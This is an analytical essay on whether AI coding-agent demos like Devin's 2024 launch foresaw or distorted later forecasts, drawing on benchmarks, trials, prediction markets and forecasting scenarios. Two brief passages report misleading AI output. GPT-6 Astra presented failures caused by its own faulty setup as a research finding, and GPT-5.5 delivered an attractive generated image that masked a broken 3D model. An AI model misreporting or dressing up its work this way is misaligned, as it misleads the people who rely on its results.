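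Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner's account comes from inside the vendor. The job also suited an agent unusually well, because the old program already defined what the new one should do, and any difference in behavior gave the agent something definite to fix. Designing Bun in the first place would have been much harder to delegate.

In September 2026, Eric Lu, who works at Cognition, used Devin to factor an 862-bit number from a public list of challenge numbers for RSA, a widely used form of encryption. The previous record, 829 bits, had stood since 2020. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two factors, while outsiders had no comparable way to check the Upwork clip.

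According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Devin adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, without inventing a new way to factor numbers, and the work ran on idle machines. Outsiders can verify the factors more easily than they can verify how much of the engineering was Devin's and how much was Lu's. The record lasted 16 days before Stephen Weis of Anthropic broke it with Claude.

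Bun and the factoring record show that agents can do very large jobs under expert supervision, but nobody outside the companies knows how many similar attempts failed.

Cognition has published a figure closer to a success rate. *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, released in November 2025, says that customers merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier. It describes Devin as senior at understanding a codebase but junior at execution, and best at jobs with clear requirements and easily verified results. Devin had trouble when the requirements changed halfway through a job.

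This is a much more believable description than "the first AI software engineer", partly because a company has little reason to invent unflattering details. The merge rate is hard to interpret, though. Customers decide what to give Devin, so the rate would rise if they got better at picking suitable work. A merged pull request may also have needed several rounds of correction.

### Freelance jobs

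The Upwork clip implied that an agent could take a job from a stranger and deliver something worth paying for. The Remote Labor Index tests roughly that claim. It comprises 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good.

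*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, a year and a half after the Upwork clip. The best agent then passed the test on 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5%.

By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best rate, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That works out at 38 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Some of the increase probably came from a better setup. The newer models could operate graphical programs and had up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of the default $50, because it costs more to run.

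One of GPT-5.5's failed projects would have looked good in a promotional clip. A client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made it with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was an untextured, misshapen block. An evaluator had to open the model to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge in place of human evaluators, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.25% that people had passed.

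Besides programming, the index covers fields such as architecture, animation, audio and graphic design. The Center for AI Safety notes that current models finish some coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, so an agent could be much better at jobs like the one in the Upwork clip than 15.8% suggests. It also reports that success on these projects doesn't fall as the time a person would need rises, so METR's horizon can't predict which projects an agent will complete. An agent may be able to complete a week-long programming task but not a short music transcription.

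Even a perfect score would not test all of the original claim, because every project in the index comes with a written brief. On Upwork, Devin never got the client's full request.

### Working as an engineer

METR's best-known evidence against the usefulness of AI for programmers is a 2025 randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

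The trial ran in early 2025, around the time the best models passed 60% on SWE-bench Verified, so models were scoring well on isolated issues in the same period that experts worked more slowly with AI. The trial measured people working with AI on code they already knew well, where they would notice a mediocre change, so it doesn't show that agents couldn't fix issues by themselves.

METR ran a follow-up, and said in its progress report for December 2025 to February 2026 that newer models probably speed developers up. But METR no longer trusts the method. Some developers declined to take part, or held back tasks they expected AI to make much quicker, because they might have had to do them without AI. That would make the measured speed-up too small. Others now run several agents on different tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task is no longer a very meaningful measure.

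The same change is visible in public code. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked three AI models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an engineer without AI. By these estimates, 2% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2025 contained more than 24 hours' worth of work. The share was 1% at the end of that year, then rose to 5% in early 2026 and 8% by the second quarter.

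Nobody can do 24 hours of unassisted work in a normal working day, so AI is very likely doing a lot of it. But the three models' estimates for the same change often differed by more than a factor of two. Epoch AI also treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI wouldn't have bothered to write some of the code.

An agent can do more programming without being able to do a software engineer's whole job. In September 2026, reviewers at Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, called GPT-6 Astra one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". They had used more than 20 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on practical tasks. Their opinion is informed by heavy use, but, much like Devin's first admirers, they had early access and published no count of failures.

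Epoch AI ran a stricter test on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results against what Epoch expects of its employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the job over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%, but people would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

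In one particularly bad mistake, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Bugs in code often produce an error message, but nothing in this experiment forced the agent to notice that its own setup was at fault.

Three weeks later, Hong (2026) reported a new round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

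The result slightly understates the models' ability. Before the October round, Epoch AI removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If it drops each task that models master, only the tasks they fail will remain. Epoch AI is also a research group, so its work is not representative of what software engineers do. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks, which suggests that an engineer's job would be easier to automate than a researcher's, at least where it consists of writing code.

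| Claim in 2024 | When outside evidence supported it | Evidence | Still unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes issues in real repositories | May 2024 for some issues; by November 2024 for most issues in the easier Verified set, mainly on vendors' own tests | Princeton's 12.47% on SWE-bench; scores on Verified rising from 53% in November 2024 to 81% a year later | Maintainers would refuse many patches that pass the tests |
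| Builds and deploys an application | March 2024 for a small program; around mid-2025 at roughly even odds, by inference | Gao's browser extension; METR's time horizons | Dependable success, and deployment to real servers |
| Completes freelance jobs | Not met for most jobs by July 2026 | 15.8% of projects in the Remote Labor Index | The other 84%, and agreeing with a client on what to make |
| Works as a software engineer | Not met by November 2026 | METR's follow-up trial and the Codex data point to faster engineers; no model met Epoch AI's employee standard | Judgement, changing requirements and noticing its own mistakes |

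## Did the demos foresee this progress, or did they only come before it?

A demo counts as a preview only if viewers could learn something from it that they couldn't have learned from the bare prediction. In March 2024, Devin's rival Magic.dev had nothing to show except its promise of a "superhuman software engineer". Coding agents have improved so much since then that this promise now looks nearly as far-sighted as Devin's launch, but it still contained no evidence about what agents could do.

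Three questions help to tell a preview from a lucky claim:

1. Novelty: did the demo show something that nobody could assume systems of the time could do?
2. Route: did the later success come by the method in the demo?
3. Track record: have similar demos usually come true?

Devin only narrowly counts as new evidence. Before March 2024, the published SWE-bench scores came from models that never ran any code, so nobody could assume that an agent would fix one real issue in seven. But the idea was a year old. AutoGPT, an open-source program from March 2023, already ran GPT-4 in a loop towards a goal the user typed in. Cognition added evidence, mainly the benchmark score, that such a loop sometimes worked on large codebases. Gergely Orosz looked for signs that Devin had helped build Cognition's own website and found none.

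### Models or scaffolds?

Cognition's own contribution to Devin was the scaffold, which let a model work alone for long stretches. Yuan and Chen report in *Cognition*, a company profile from the venture capital firm Contrary, that early versions relied on other companies' models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. If later gains came mostly from better models, the demo showed only part of what produced them.

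In 2024 the design of the software around the model made a large difference. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo in three setups on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-issue subset of the benchmark. The model resolved 2.67% of issues when it read some files and wrote a patch in one go, and 11% when it could use an ordinary Linux shell. It resolved 18% with an interface designed for language models, which showed files 100 lines at a time and rejected edits that contained syntax errors.

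Later, the choice of model mattered more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores for the same scaffolds with older and newer Claude models. The table shows them alongside the Princeton results. Scores are comparable only within each row, because Lite and Verified contain different issues.

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Before | After |
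|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot patch to plain shell (Lite) | GPT-4 Turbo | 2.67% | 11% |
| Plain shell to custom interface (Lite) | GPT-4 Turbo | 11% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 (Verified) | SWE-agent with tools | 49.0% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 (Verified) | mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands (Verified) | Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% |

With Opus 4.5, Mini-SWE-agent, which is only about 100 lines of Python, scores within one percentage point of OpenHands, a full-featured agent framework. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. On this kind of task, stronger models seem to depend much less on the software around them.

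METR (2026) found something similar on its longer tasks when it compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI tune for their own models. METR resampled the results many times. Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the resamples with Opus 4.5, or about half, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% with GPT-5. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the commercial tools, because people mostly use them interactively. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply.

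Other tests suggest the opposite. *ISO-Bench* (2026) asked agents to speed up two programs that serve language models, vLLM and SGLang. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model in both scaffolds, Claude Code succeeded on 46.2% of the vLLM tasks and a rival scaffold on 28.2%. On SGLang, Claude Code succeeded on 26.7% and the rival on 80.0%. The SGLang figures are consistent with as few as 15 tasks, so the exact gap means little, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests work beyond fixing issues, also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models do notably better in their makers' own scaffolds than in mini-SWE-agent. In their makers' scaffolds, the models explored the code and ran commands about 1.5 to 2 times as much.

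Gundlach, Brown and colleagues make the strongest claim for scaffolds. They analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard of agent benchmarks and found that, after allowing for the benchmark and the cost of each run, scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. In some cases, changing the scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. But many of those benchmarks don't involve fixing code, and the data can't show whether scaffolds improved over time, which is what matters for Devin.

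Cost may explain much of the disagreement. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the choice of scaffold changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while success rates with the same model differed by no more than eight percentage points. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) also found that scaffolds affected cost more than accuracy for the open-weight models they tested. A 40-fold difference in cost should matter a lot to a buyer, but it matters less to someone asking whether agents would ever be able to do the work.

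None of these comparisons separates the effect of reinforcement learning from other improvements to the models. Cognition's clips couldn't have shown its contribution either, because that training happens before the agent starts a job. The agent design may have helped indirectly, because a model in training can attempt tasks in a shell, and tests can score its attempts.

I don't think anyone can give exact shares to the model and the design.

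The large gains needed both a better model and a way for it to run code. Even a better model can't correct its mistakes if it can't run the code, and GPT-4 Turbo still failed on most issues when it had a shell.

### The case that Devin was early

People close to Cognition argue that the design was right but the models were too weak. In the introduction to *The Age of Async Agents*, a May 2026 Latent Space podcast episode, the host calls agents that work unattended in the cloud one of the boldest bets of 2024, because the models "weren't good enough yet". Walden Yan, Cognition's co-founder and chief product officer, recalled rebuilding Devin around Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He said much of that work was "stripping out parts of Devin" that the better model no longer needed.

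Yan's account supports the idea that weak models were holding Devin back. It also means that some of the original design was a workaround for those models, so it didn't show how later agents would work. The parts of the design that lasted were more basic. Yan said Cognition had kept the agent's "brain" separate from the machine it works on since the beginning, and had built its own virtual machine system because ordinary cloud servers could take ten minutes to wake up.

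Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, gave a similar account in Anthropic's *Building an autonomous AI engineer*. He said the main problem before today's models was inconsistency, since some runs worked but the results varied too much to trust. When Claude Sonnet 3.6 came out in 2024, Cognition began using it internally and merged 3.5 times as many pull requests per week.

If the demos were previews, we would expect a jump like that after a change of model. But Anthropic published the interview to promote Claude, and Cognition sells a product built partly on Claude. Merged pull requests also rise when engineers give the agent more work. The scaffold also changed. Wu said that 50 to 70 engineers work on fitting models into the product.

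The long unattended runs took longest to become practical. Latent Space describes an intermediate stage in which developers ran agents such as Claude Code on their own machines. Cole Murray, who built an open-source system similar to Devin, told the podcast that agents couldn't go from a good specification to a finished pull request with little friction until around December 2025, 21 months after Devin's launch. Devin's share of the commits (saved code changes) in Cognition's repositories then rose from 16% in January 2026 to 80% in March.

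Agents still had limits. Cognition tried building whole products with agents and no code review, and Yan said that, as of December, this worked for about two weeks. After that, changing the colour of one button could mean finding ten different versions of it in the code.

Devin does fairly well on the route test. Viewers who concluded from the clips that better models in the same kind of loop would do real engineering were right. But the clips gave them no reason to expect much better models within two years.

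### Why launch in March 2024?

If Cognition launched Devin because agents had become capable enough, the timing was evidence of progress. But Orosz suggested that the launch was "a well-choreographed show performed out of necessity". He thought competition from GitHub Copilot had pushed start-ups into making such claims. Copilot had more than 1.3 million paying developers at the time, and its price of about $20 a month was hard to compete with. Cognition also announced a $21 million funding round alongside Devin.

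On this account, the launch date depended on competitors and investors, not on how close dependable agents were. That is probably right about the wording and staging but less convincing about the date, because Copilot had dominated the market since 2021, yet the wave of "AI engineers" came only after GPT-4. Yuan and Chen describe the founders struggling for hours with a server problem just before Christmas 2023, until Devin found and deleted the faulty file. If the story is accurate, something had started to work shortly before the launch. But forecasters could already try GPT-4 themselves, so the launch date added little to what they knew.

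A commercial motive is a reason to give a demo less weight, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Orosz also doubted that "AI developers" would do most of the work, but Cognition's commit figures suggest that by 2026 they did in at least one company, Cognition itself, which sells the agent.

### How often do such demos come true?

The track record depends on which demos count as similar. Five earlier or later cases are useful for comparison, not counting Devin, which is the case in question.

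In 1995 two Carnegie Mellon researchers crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself about 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving itself and claimed in a caption that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. According to a 2023 Reuters report, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified that the company had mapped the route in advance and that a test car hit a fence during filming. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. Its cars relied on laser sensors and detailed maps, unlike the ones Tesla was selling.

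AutoGPT is the closest comparison to Devin. Anyone could download it, so users soon discovered that it tended to repeat itself and run up bills without finishing. Its basic loop is still in use, and with much better models it now completes many programming tasks. The more ambitious idea, that a user could type in a goal such as building a business and walk away, hasn't come true in the same way.

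Rabbit unveiled the r1, a $199 handheld device, in January 2024. The company said a "large action model" would operate apps for the user, and its founder showed the device ordering a pizza. When the r1 shipped that spring, it worked with only a handful of services, and reviewers found it unreliable. Anthropic released a test version of a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in January 2025. By 2026 Yan thought models had become much better at this, though he considered clicking the right button the easier part of testing an app. The r1 was a poor product, but other companies have since built part of what Rabbit described.

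The fifth case was a claimed result, not a staged video. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). On his site, "open" meant only that he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers he didn't know about. Weil deleted the post.

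The error arose as the news spread. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had asked ChatGPT about one problem that looked too easy to be open, and it pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found published solutions to nine more. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sellke described the problems as "listed as open", which was accurate, but Weil restated this as "previously unsolved".

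AI soon did what Weil had wrongly claimed it had already done. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes another false alarm from Christmas Day 2025, when two young enthusiasts announced a solution that turned out to be in a 1977 paper by Erdős. By 4 January they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a different problem, number 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

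On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a famous conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, 2026). Erdős had conjectured that the maximum number grows only slightly faster than $n$. The model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, for a fixed $\delta$ above zero and infinitely many values of $n$. The proof used ideas from algebraic number theory. Weil's example had shown a model searching the literature, so it was a good preview of literature search but a poor one of original proof.

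| Demo or claim | Date | True within a year? | True by late 2026? | By the route shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon's drive | 1995 | No | Yes, in some cities, from 2020 | Mostly not |
| Tesla's video | October 2016 | No | Yes, through Waymo, from 2020 | No |
| AutoGPT | March 2023 | No | For many programming tasks | Yes, with better models |
| Rabbit r1 | January 2024 | Only in other companies' early tests | Partly | Unclear |
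| GPT-5 and Erdős | October 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |

The demos can look prophetic or worthless depending on the choice of cases and deadline. One of the five came true within a year. If the r1 counts, three of the five came true within three years, or three of three without the driving cases. With no deadline, all five came true at least in part, but only AutoGPT clearly succeeded by the method its demo showed.

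Small changes in the deadline can also change whether a forecast counts as correct. In February 2026, Scientific American reported that AI was "still nowhere near" solving major open problems in mathematics. Someone scoring Weil's claim against that standard would have marked it a failure in April and a success in June.

The driving cases may be a poor match for Devin. A car that drives well 98% of the time is dangerous without a human driver, whereas a programmer can run the tests and throw away a bad patch. Agents like Devin can therefore become useful at a much lower success rate than cars can, and the wait between a first success and a useful product should be shorter. By the same reasoning, the r1 is closer to the cars when it spends its owner's money.

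Success stories about AI in mathematics also tend to leave out how many problems were tried. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The two researchers gave five models the same 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none, although Bloom had chosen the problems for their interest and difficulty. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the 372 results OpenAI released in October 2026 came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9%. An earlier OpenAI announcement had a rate of 45%. Both releases showed that AI could solve open problems, but their success rates would lead to very different forecasts.

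Even a well-chosen hit rate should be compared with the rate for similar claims made without a demo. AI improved so quickly at programming and mathematics after 2023 that many bold predictions came at least partly true, including much of what Magic.dev had promised to build without showing anything. If claims with demos came true no more often than claims without them, the demos added nothing to the forecast. Nobody seems to have collected the data for this comparison.

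## Did the demos distort forecasts?

A demo distorts a forecast if the forecaster would have been closer to the truth without seeing it. Let $f_0$ be the forecast someone would have made without the demo, $f_1$ the forecast they made after watching it, and $x$ what happened. The demo did harm if

$$|f_1-x|>|f_0-x|$$

Suppose someone gives agents a 20% chance of passing some score by a certain date, then watches a demo video and raises the estimate to 50%. If no agent passes that score by then, the video has increased the forecast's error from 20 percentage points to 50.

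One miss proves little, though. Even if the video justified raising a forecast from 20% to 30%, the event would still fail to happen 70% of the time, and the forecaster would then look worse for having watched the video. The bigger difficulty is that hardly anyone writes down $f_0$, the forecast just before a launch video comes out, so the records mostly contain the other two numbers.

### A lost bet and a lucky curve

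Some of the most useful reactions to Devin from the time are in the comments under Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Devin*, from March 2024. One commenter posted two "unjustified predictions": that Devin would turn out to be a pile of prompts and scaffolding around GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and that someone would build an agent scoring at least 80% on SWE-bench within six months. The commenter had bet a friend on the second at even odds, which makes sense only if they thought it at least 50% likely.

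The first prediction held up fairly well, since early versions of Devin ran on other companies' models, including GPT-4 Turbo. The second was far off. In August 2024, with about a month left, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 16% on the full benchmark. The commenter paid up and later wrote that people who bet on a benchmark should understand it and "not just bet on vibes".

This looks like distortion, but the bet already existed when the commenter mentioned it, and nobody knows what they believed before Devin's launch. If Devin did prompt the bet, the benchmark score may have misled them more than the videos did. The best published score without help in finding the right files rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to Devin's 13.86% in March 2024. If scores had kept multiplying at that rate, they would have reached 80% by late July, but much of the jump came from a one-time change, letting a model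 run code.

A straight line through the same two scores reaches 80% in July 2026. With so little data, the choice of curve changes the projected date by two years.

Another commenter fitted a polynomial to the scores by model release date and projected a score of 80% or more by November 2025. The comment dates from around August 2024, judging by the bettor's reply that one month remained. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified in November 2025, so the forecast seems to have been right to the month.

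The commenter called the method "very naive", and its forecast was right partly by luck. The curve started from scores on the full benchmark, but the 80.9% came from the easier Verified subset. The commenter also warned that contamination might have raised the scores.

A score of 80% may be impossible on the full benchmark. Another reader pointed out that some hidden tests require a function name that the issue never mentions, so a good fix can fail. If more than a fifth of the issues have faults like this, an agent could reach 80% only by guessing or remembering the expected answer. The bettor came to think the bet had probably been unwinnable, but added that they would have lost anyway.

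The two test sets are easy to mix up. *SWE-Bench Progression Timeline*, a personal tracking page, compares Claude 2's 1.96% on one with Opus 4.5's 80.9% on the other and calls the difference a 41-fold improvement.

The curve-fitter also argued that better models would need fewer of the elaborate prompts and workarounds that agents relied on in 2024. This argument deserves more credit than the forecast date, because later results with mini-SWE-agent support it.

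### What Mowshowitz got wrong

Mowshowitz assumed that the demos were cherry-picked but made an exception for Devin because Patrick Collison, whom he considered credible, had vouched for it. A commenter replied that Collison was an investor in Cognition. Mowshowitz also had better evidence, including a half-hour session in which an outside developer, Mckay Wrigley, used Devin on camera.

He reported changing his mind, which is rare in these records. He wrote that automated software engineering looked "a lot closer" than it had a week earlier, or at least that progress looked faster. He still thought it was at least three to five years away, and he expected agents to get much better with GPT-5 and its rivals.

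The part about better models was right, as the growth in METR's time horizons up to GPT-5 shows. The three-to-five-year estimate has held so far, since no model met Epoch AI's employee standard in November 2026, but nobody can score it properly before March 2027.

Mowshowitz's estimate of what Devin could already do was much worse. As a commenter pointed out, he had mistaken its SWE-bench score of 13.8% for the share of Upwork jobs it could complete. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index passed 13.8% some time between October 2025 and July 2026. By that rough standard, he credited Devin with an ability that agents gained around two years later. The comparison is a bit harsh, because the index covers much more than programming and he had assumed that Devin would do the easiest jobs.

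This is the clearest distortion in the discussion, and the launch materials probably caused it. Cognition's announcement on X put the benchmark score and the Upwork claim side by side, whereas someone who had read only the technical report would have had no reason to think about Upwork. Yet the error seems to have done little harm to his forecast. He was enthusiastic about the launch, but his estimate of "at least three to five years" was the same as that of Bindu Reddy, chief executive of the AI company Abacus.AI, whom he quoted as a sceptic. She introduced hers by saying that AI was "NOWHERE near" automating software engineering.

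Devin didn't make everyone in the thread more optimistic. One commenter said that getting from AutoGPT to Devin had taken longer than they first expected.

### Did the markets move?

Prediction markets could in principle supply the missing $f_0$, because they record prices before and after each piece of news. The most relevant one from March 2024 was Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?* Manifold is a site where people bet play money, called mana. A price of 60% means traders collectively put the chance at about 60%.

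Traders noticed Devin, and someone posted Cognition's announcement. The person running the market promised to wait a few days to make sure the result was legitimate and then settle the 4% and 8% answers as "yes", and both were settled. A vendor's claim about its own product therefore decided part of the market, although the Princeton team's 12.47% would have justified the same decision within two months.

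Trading was very light. One person bought 50 mana of "yes" on the 16% answer. A participant complained that Cognition had tested Devin only on pull requests, and another replied that SWE-bench contains only pull requests. In Manifold's related market for agents that get some help, *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench WITH assistance, by 2028?*, someone asked whether anybody with access to Devin could run the benchmark, which was a good question because most people had no access.

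Even a visible jump in such a market would be weak evidence about what forecasters believed. At one point, prices on the first market implied a 93% chance that an agent would reach 80% and a 95% chance that one would reach 90%. Those probabilities are inconsistent, because any agent that reaches 90% has also reached 80%. Traders would have corrected this quickly in a market with enough money in it.

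Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after comparison for Metaculus, a larger forecasting site, or for Manifold's broader questions about AI. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus eight days before Devin's launch and a rise in March could have been a reaction to either.

### How much did *Situational Awareness* rely on Devin?

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*. It became one of the best-known arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive by 2027. He used AGI to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The essay is an obvious place to check whether Devin's demo misled an influential forecaster.

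*Situational Awareness* mentions Devin twice in its opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. Aschenbrenner first uses it to show how much scaffolding can add, saying that GPT-4 rises from about 2% on SWE-bench to "14-23%" inside Devin. But Cognition reported the 23% from a separate experiment on 100 issues, in which it gave Devin the tests that its fix would have to pass. Aschenbrenner later calls Devin an early peek at an automated software engineer and a "useful teaser", but admits he doesn't know how well it works in practice.

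His forecast depends mainly on trends in computing, which are independent of the Devin demo. He estimated that the effective computing power behind the best models, counting both hardware and better algorithms, grew by a factor of roughly 30,000 to a million between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He expected another increase of about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, and so a jump in ability similar to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by the end of 2027.

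The other part of the argument is what he calls "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or more time to think. These changes would turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague. Devin was one of several examples. Another was METR's finding that better training, tools and scaffolding raised the same basic GPT-4 model's success rate on METR's agent tasks from 5% to nearly 40%.

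Removing Devin would therefore remove only one illustration from the essay. But Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling the hardest of his three kinds of progress to quantify, and a vivid example can influence readers more when the numbers are weak. A reader who concluded that an automated engineer already half existed would have got that impression from Devin, not from the compute trend.

Nobody can yet judge the whole forecast, because 2027 hasn't happened. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades some of the claims that have come due and marks only one "Wrong". On the claim that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026, it cites scores of about 83% on a test of knowledge work and about 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark. The grader also runs the scorecard website and acknowledges that the "Wrong" verdict depends on how one reads an ambiguous passage.

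### Forecasts scored on 2025

A better test is to look at many forecasts on the same questions. If the demos had inflated expectations generally, forecasters should have overestimated agents' scores.

The AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked people around the start of 2025 to predict where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the 421 responses with what happened.

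| Measure | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing issues) | 55%, then 72% after OpenAI's o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
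| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the five benchmarks on which the median forecast was too high. OSWorld is the closest of the five to what the Rabbit r1 had promised, because it tests agents that click around a computer, roughly as the r1 was supposed to do with apps. After the r1 flopped in public, forecasters guessed nearly 13 points too low on OSWorld. The demos don't seem to have made these forecasters too optimistic.

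The respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, although they were not a cautious group. The organisers recruited mostly through X and a newsletter, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Epoch AI reports that those who expected a high score on SWE-bench Verified argued that its tasks suited the new reasoning models, that companies were training specifically to do well on it, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start climbing. These arguments have little to do with promotional videos. The forecasters may just have underestimated the difficulty of the hardest issues. The models that Epoch AI had run had solved 87% of the issues between them, so the median forecast of 88% required a single model to solve more than all of them combined.

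In late October 2025, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* gave a 59% chance that the final score would be between 75% and 85%, which it was, and a 31% chance that it would be between 85% and 90%. Their forecast was much easier to make because only two months remained and the best models already scored in the high seventies.

*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicted that agents would go from 72% on SWE-bench Verified to 85% by mid-2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the best score by then as 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, which is a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13.

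Readers debated how to score this. In a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), one of the scenario's co-authors explained that "mid 2025" ran to the end of August. Another reader noted that Claude Sonnet 4 had already reached 80.2% when it made several attempts in parallel and a scoring system picked one. Counting that result would cut the shortfall from about 10 points to 5, but it would compare one model's best of several attempts with another's single attempt.

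The group's other predictions for 2025 were more accurate. It estimates that overall measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, and METR's 80% time horizon kept up with the group's central model, though it lagged behind an erroneous curve the group had published.

Demos probably didn't cause the SWE-bench miss, because the scenario's forecasters had discounted them and were still too optimistic about the benchmark. They predicted that the agents of 2025 would be impressive "in cherry-picked examples" but unreliable in practice, and that people would share stories of agents bungling tasks. Answer.AI had found much the same with Devin a few months before.

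### Did the debunking mislead sceptics?

The demos could also have made some forecasts too low, because people who saw Devin's launch discredited might have concluded that agents were mostly hype.

A failed product should hardly change a long-range forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that an early agent had an 80% chance of disappointing its users if dependable agents were two years away, and a 95% chance if they were ten years away. The disappointment would then be about 1.2 times as likely under the ten-year timeline, so someone who had thought the two timelines equally likely should raise the probability of the longer one from 50% to only 54%.

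Some people do seem to have reasoned from early failures. In a 2024 discussion of how general language models are, one participant had expected models to become really impressive once someone gave them goals and long-term memory. They then saw that such systems "don't actually do that well" and gradually came to doubt their first impression of the models. Someone else asked whether anybody should have expected the first public attempts, such as AutoGPT, to succeed. That objection is right, and it follows the same reasoning as the calculation above.

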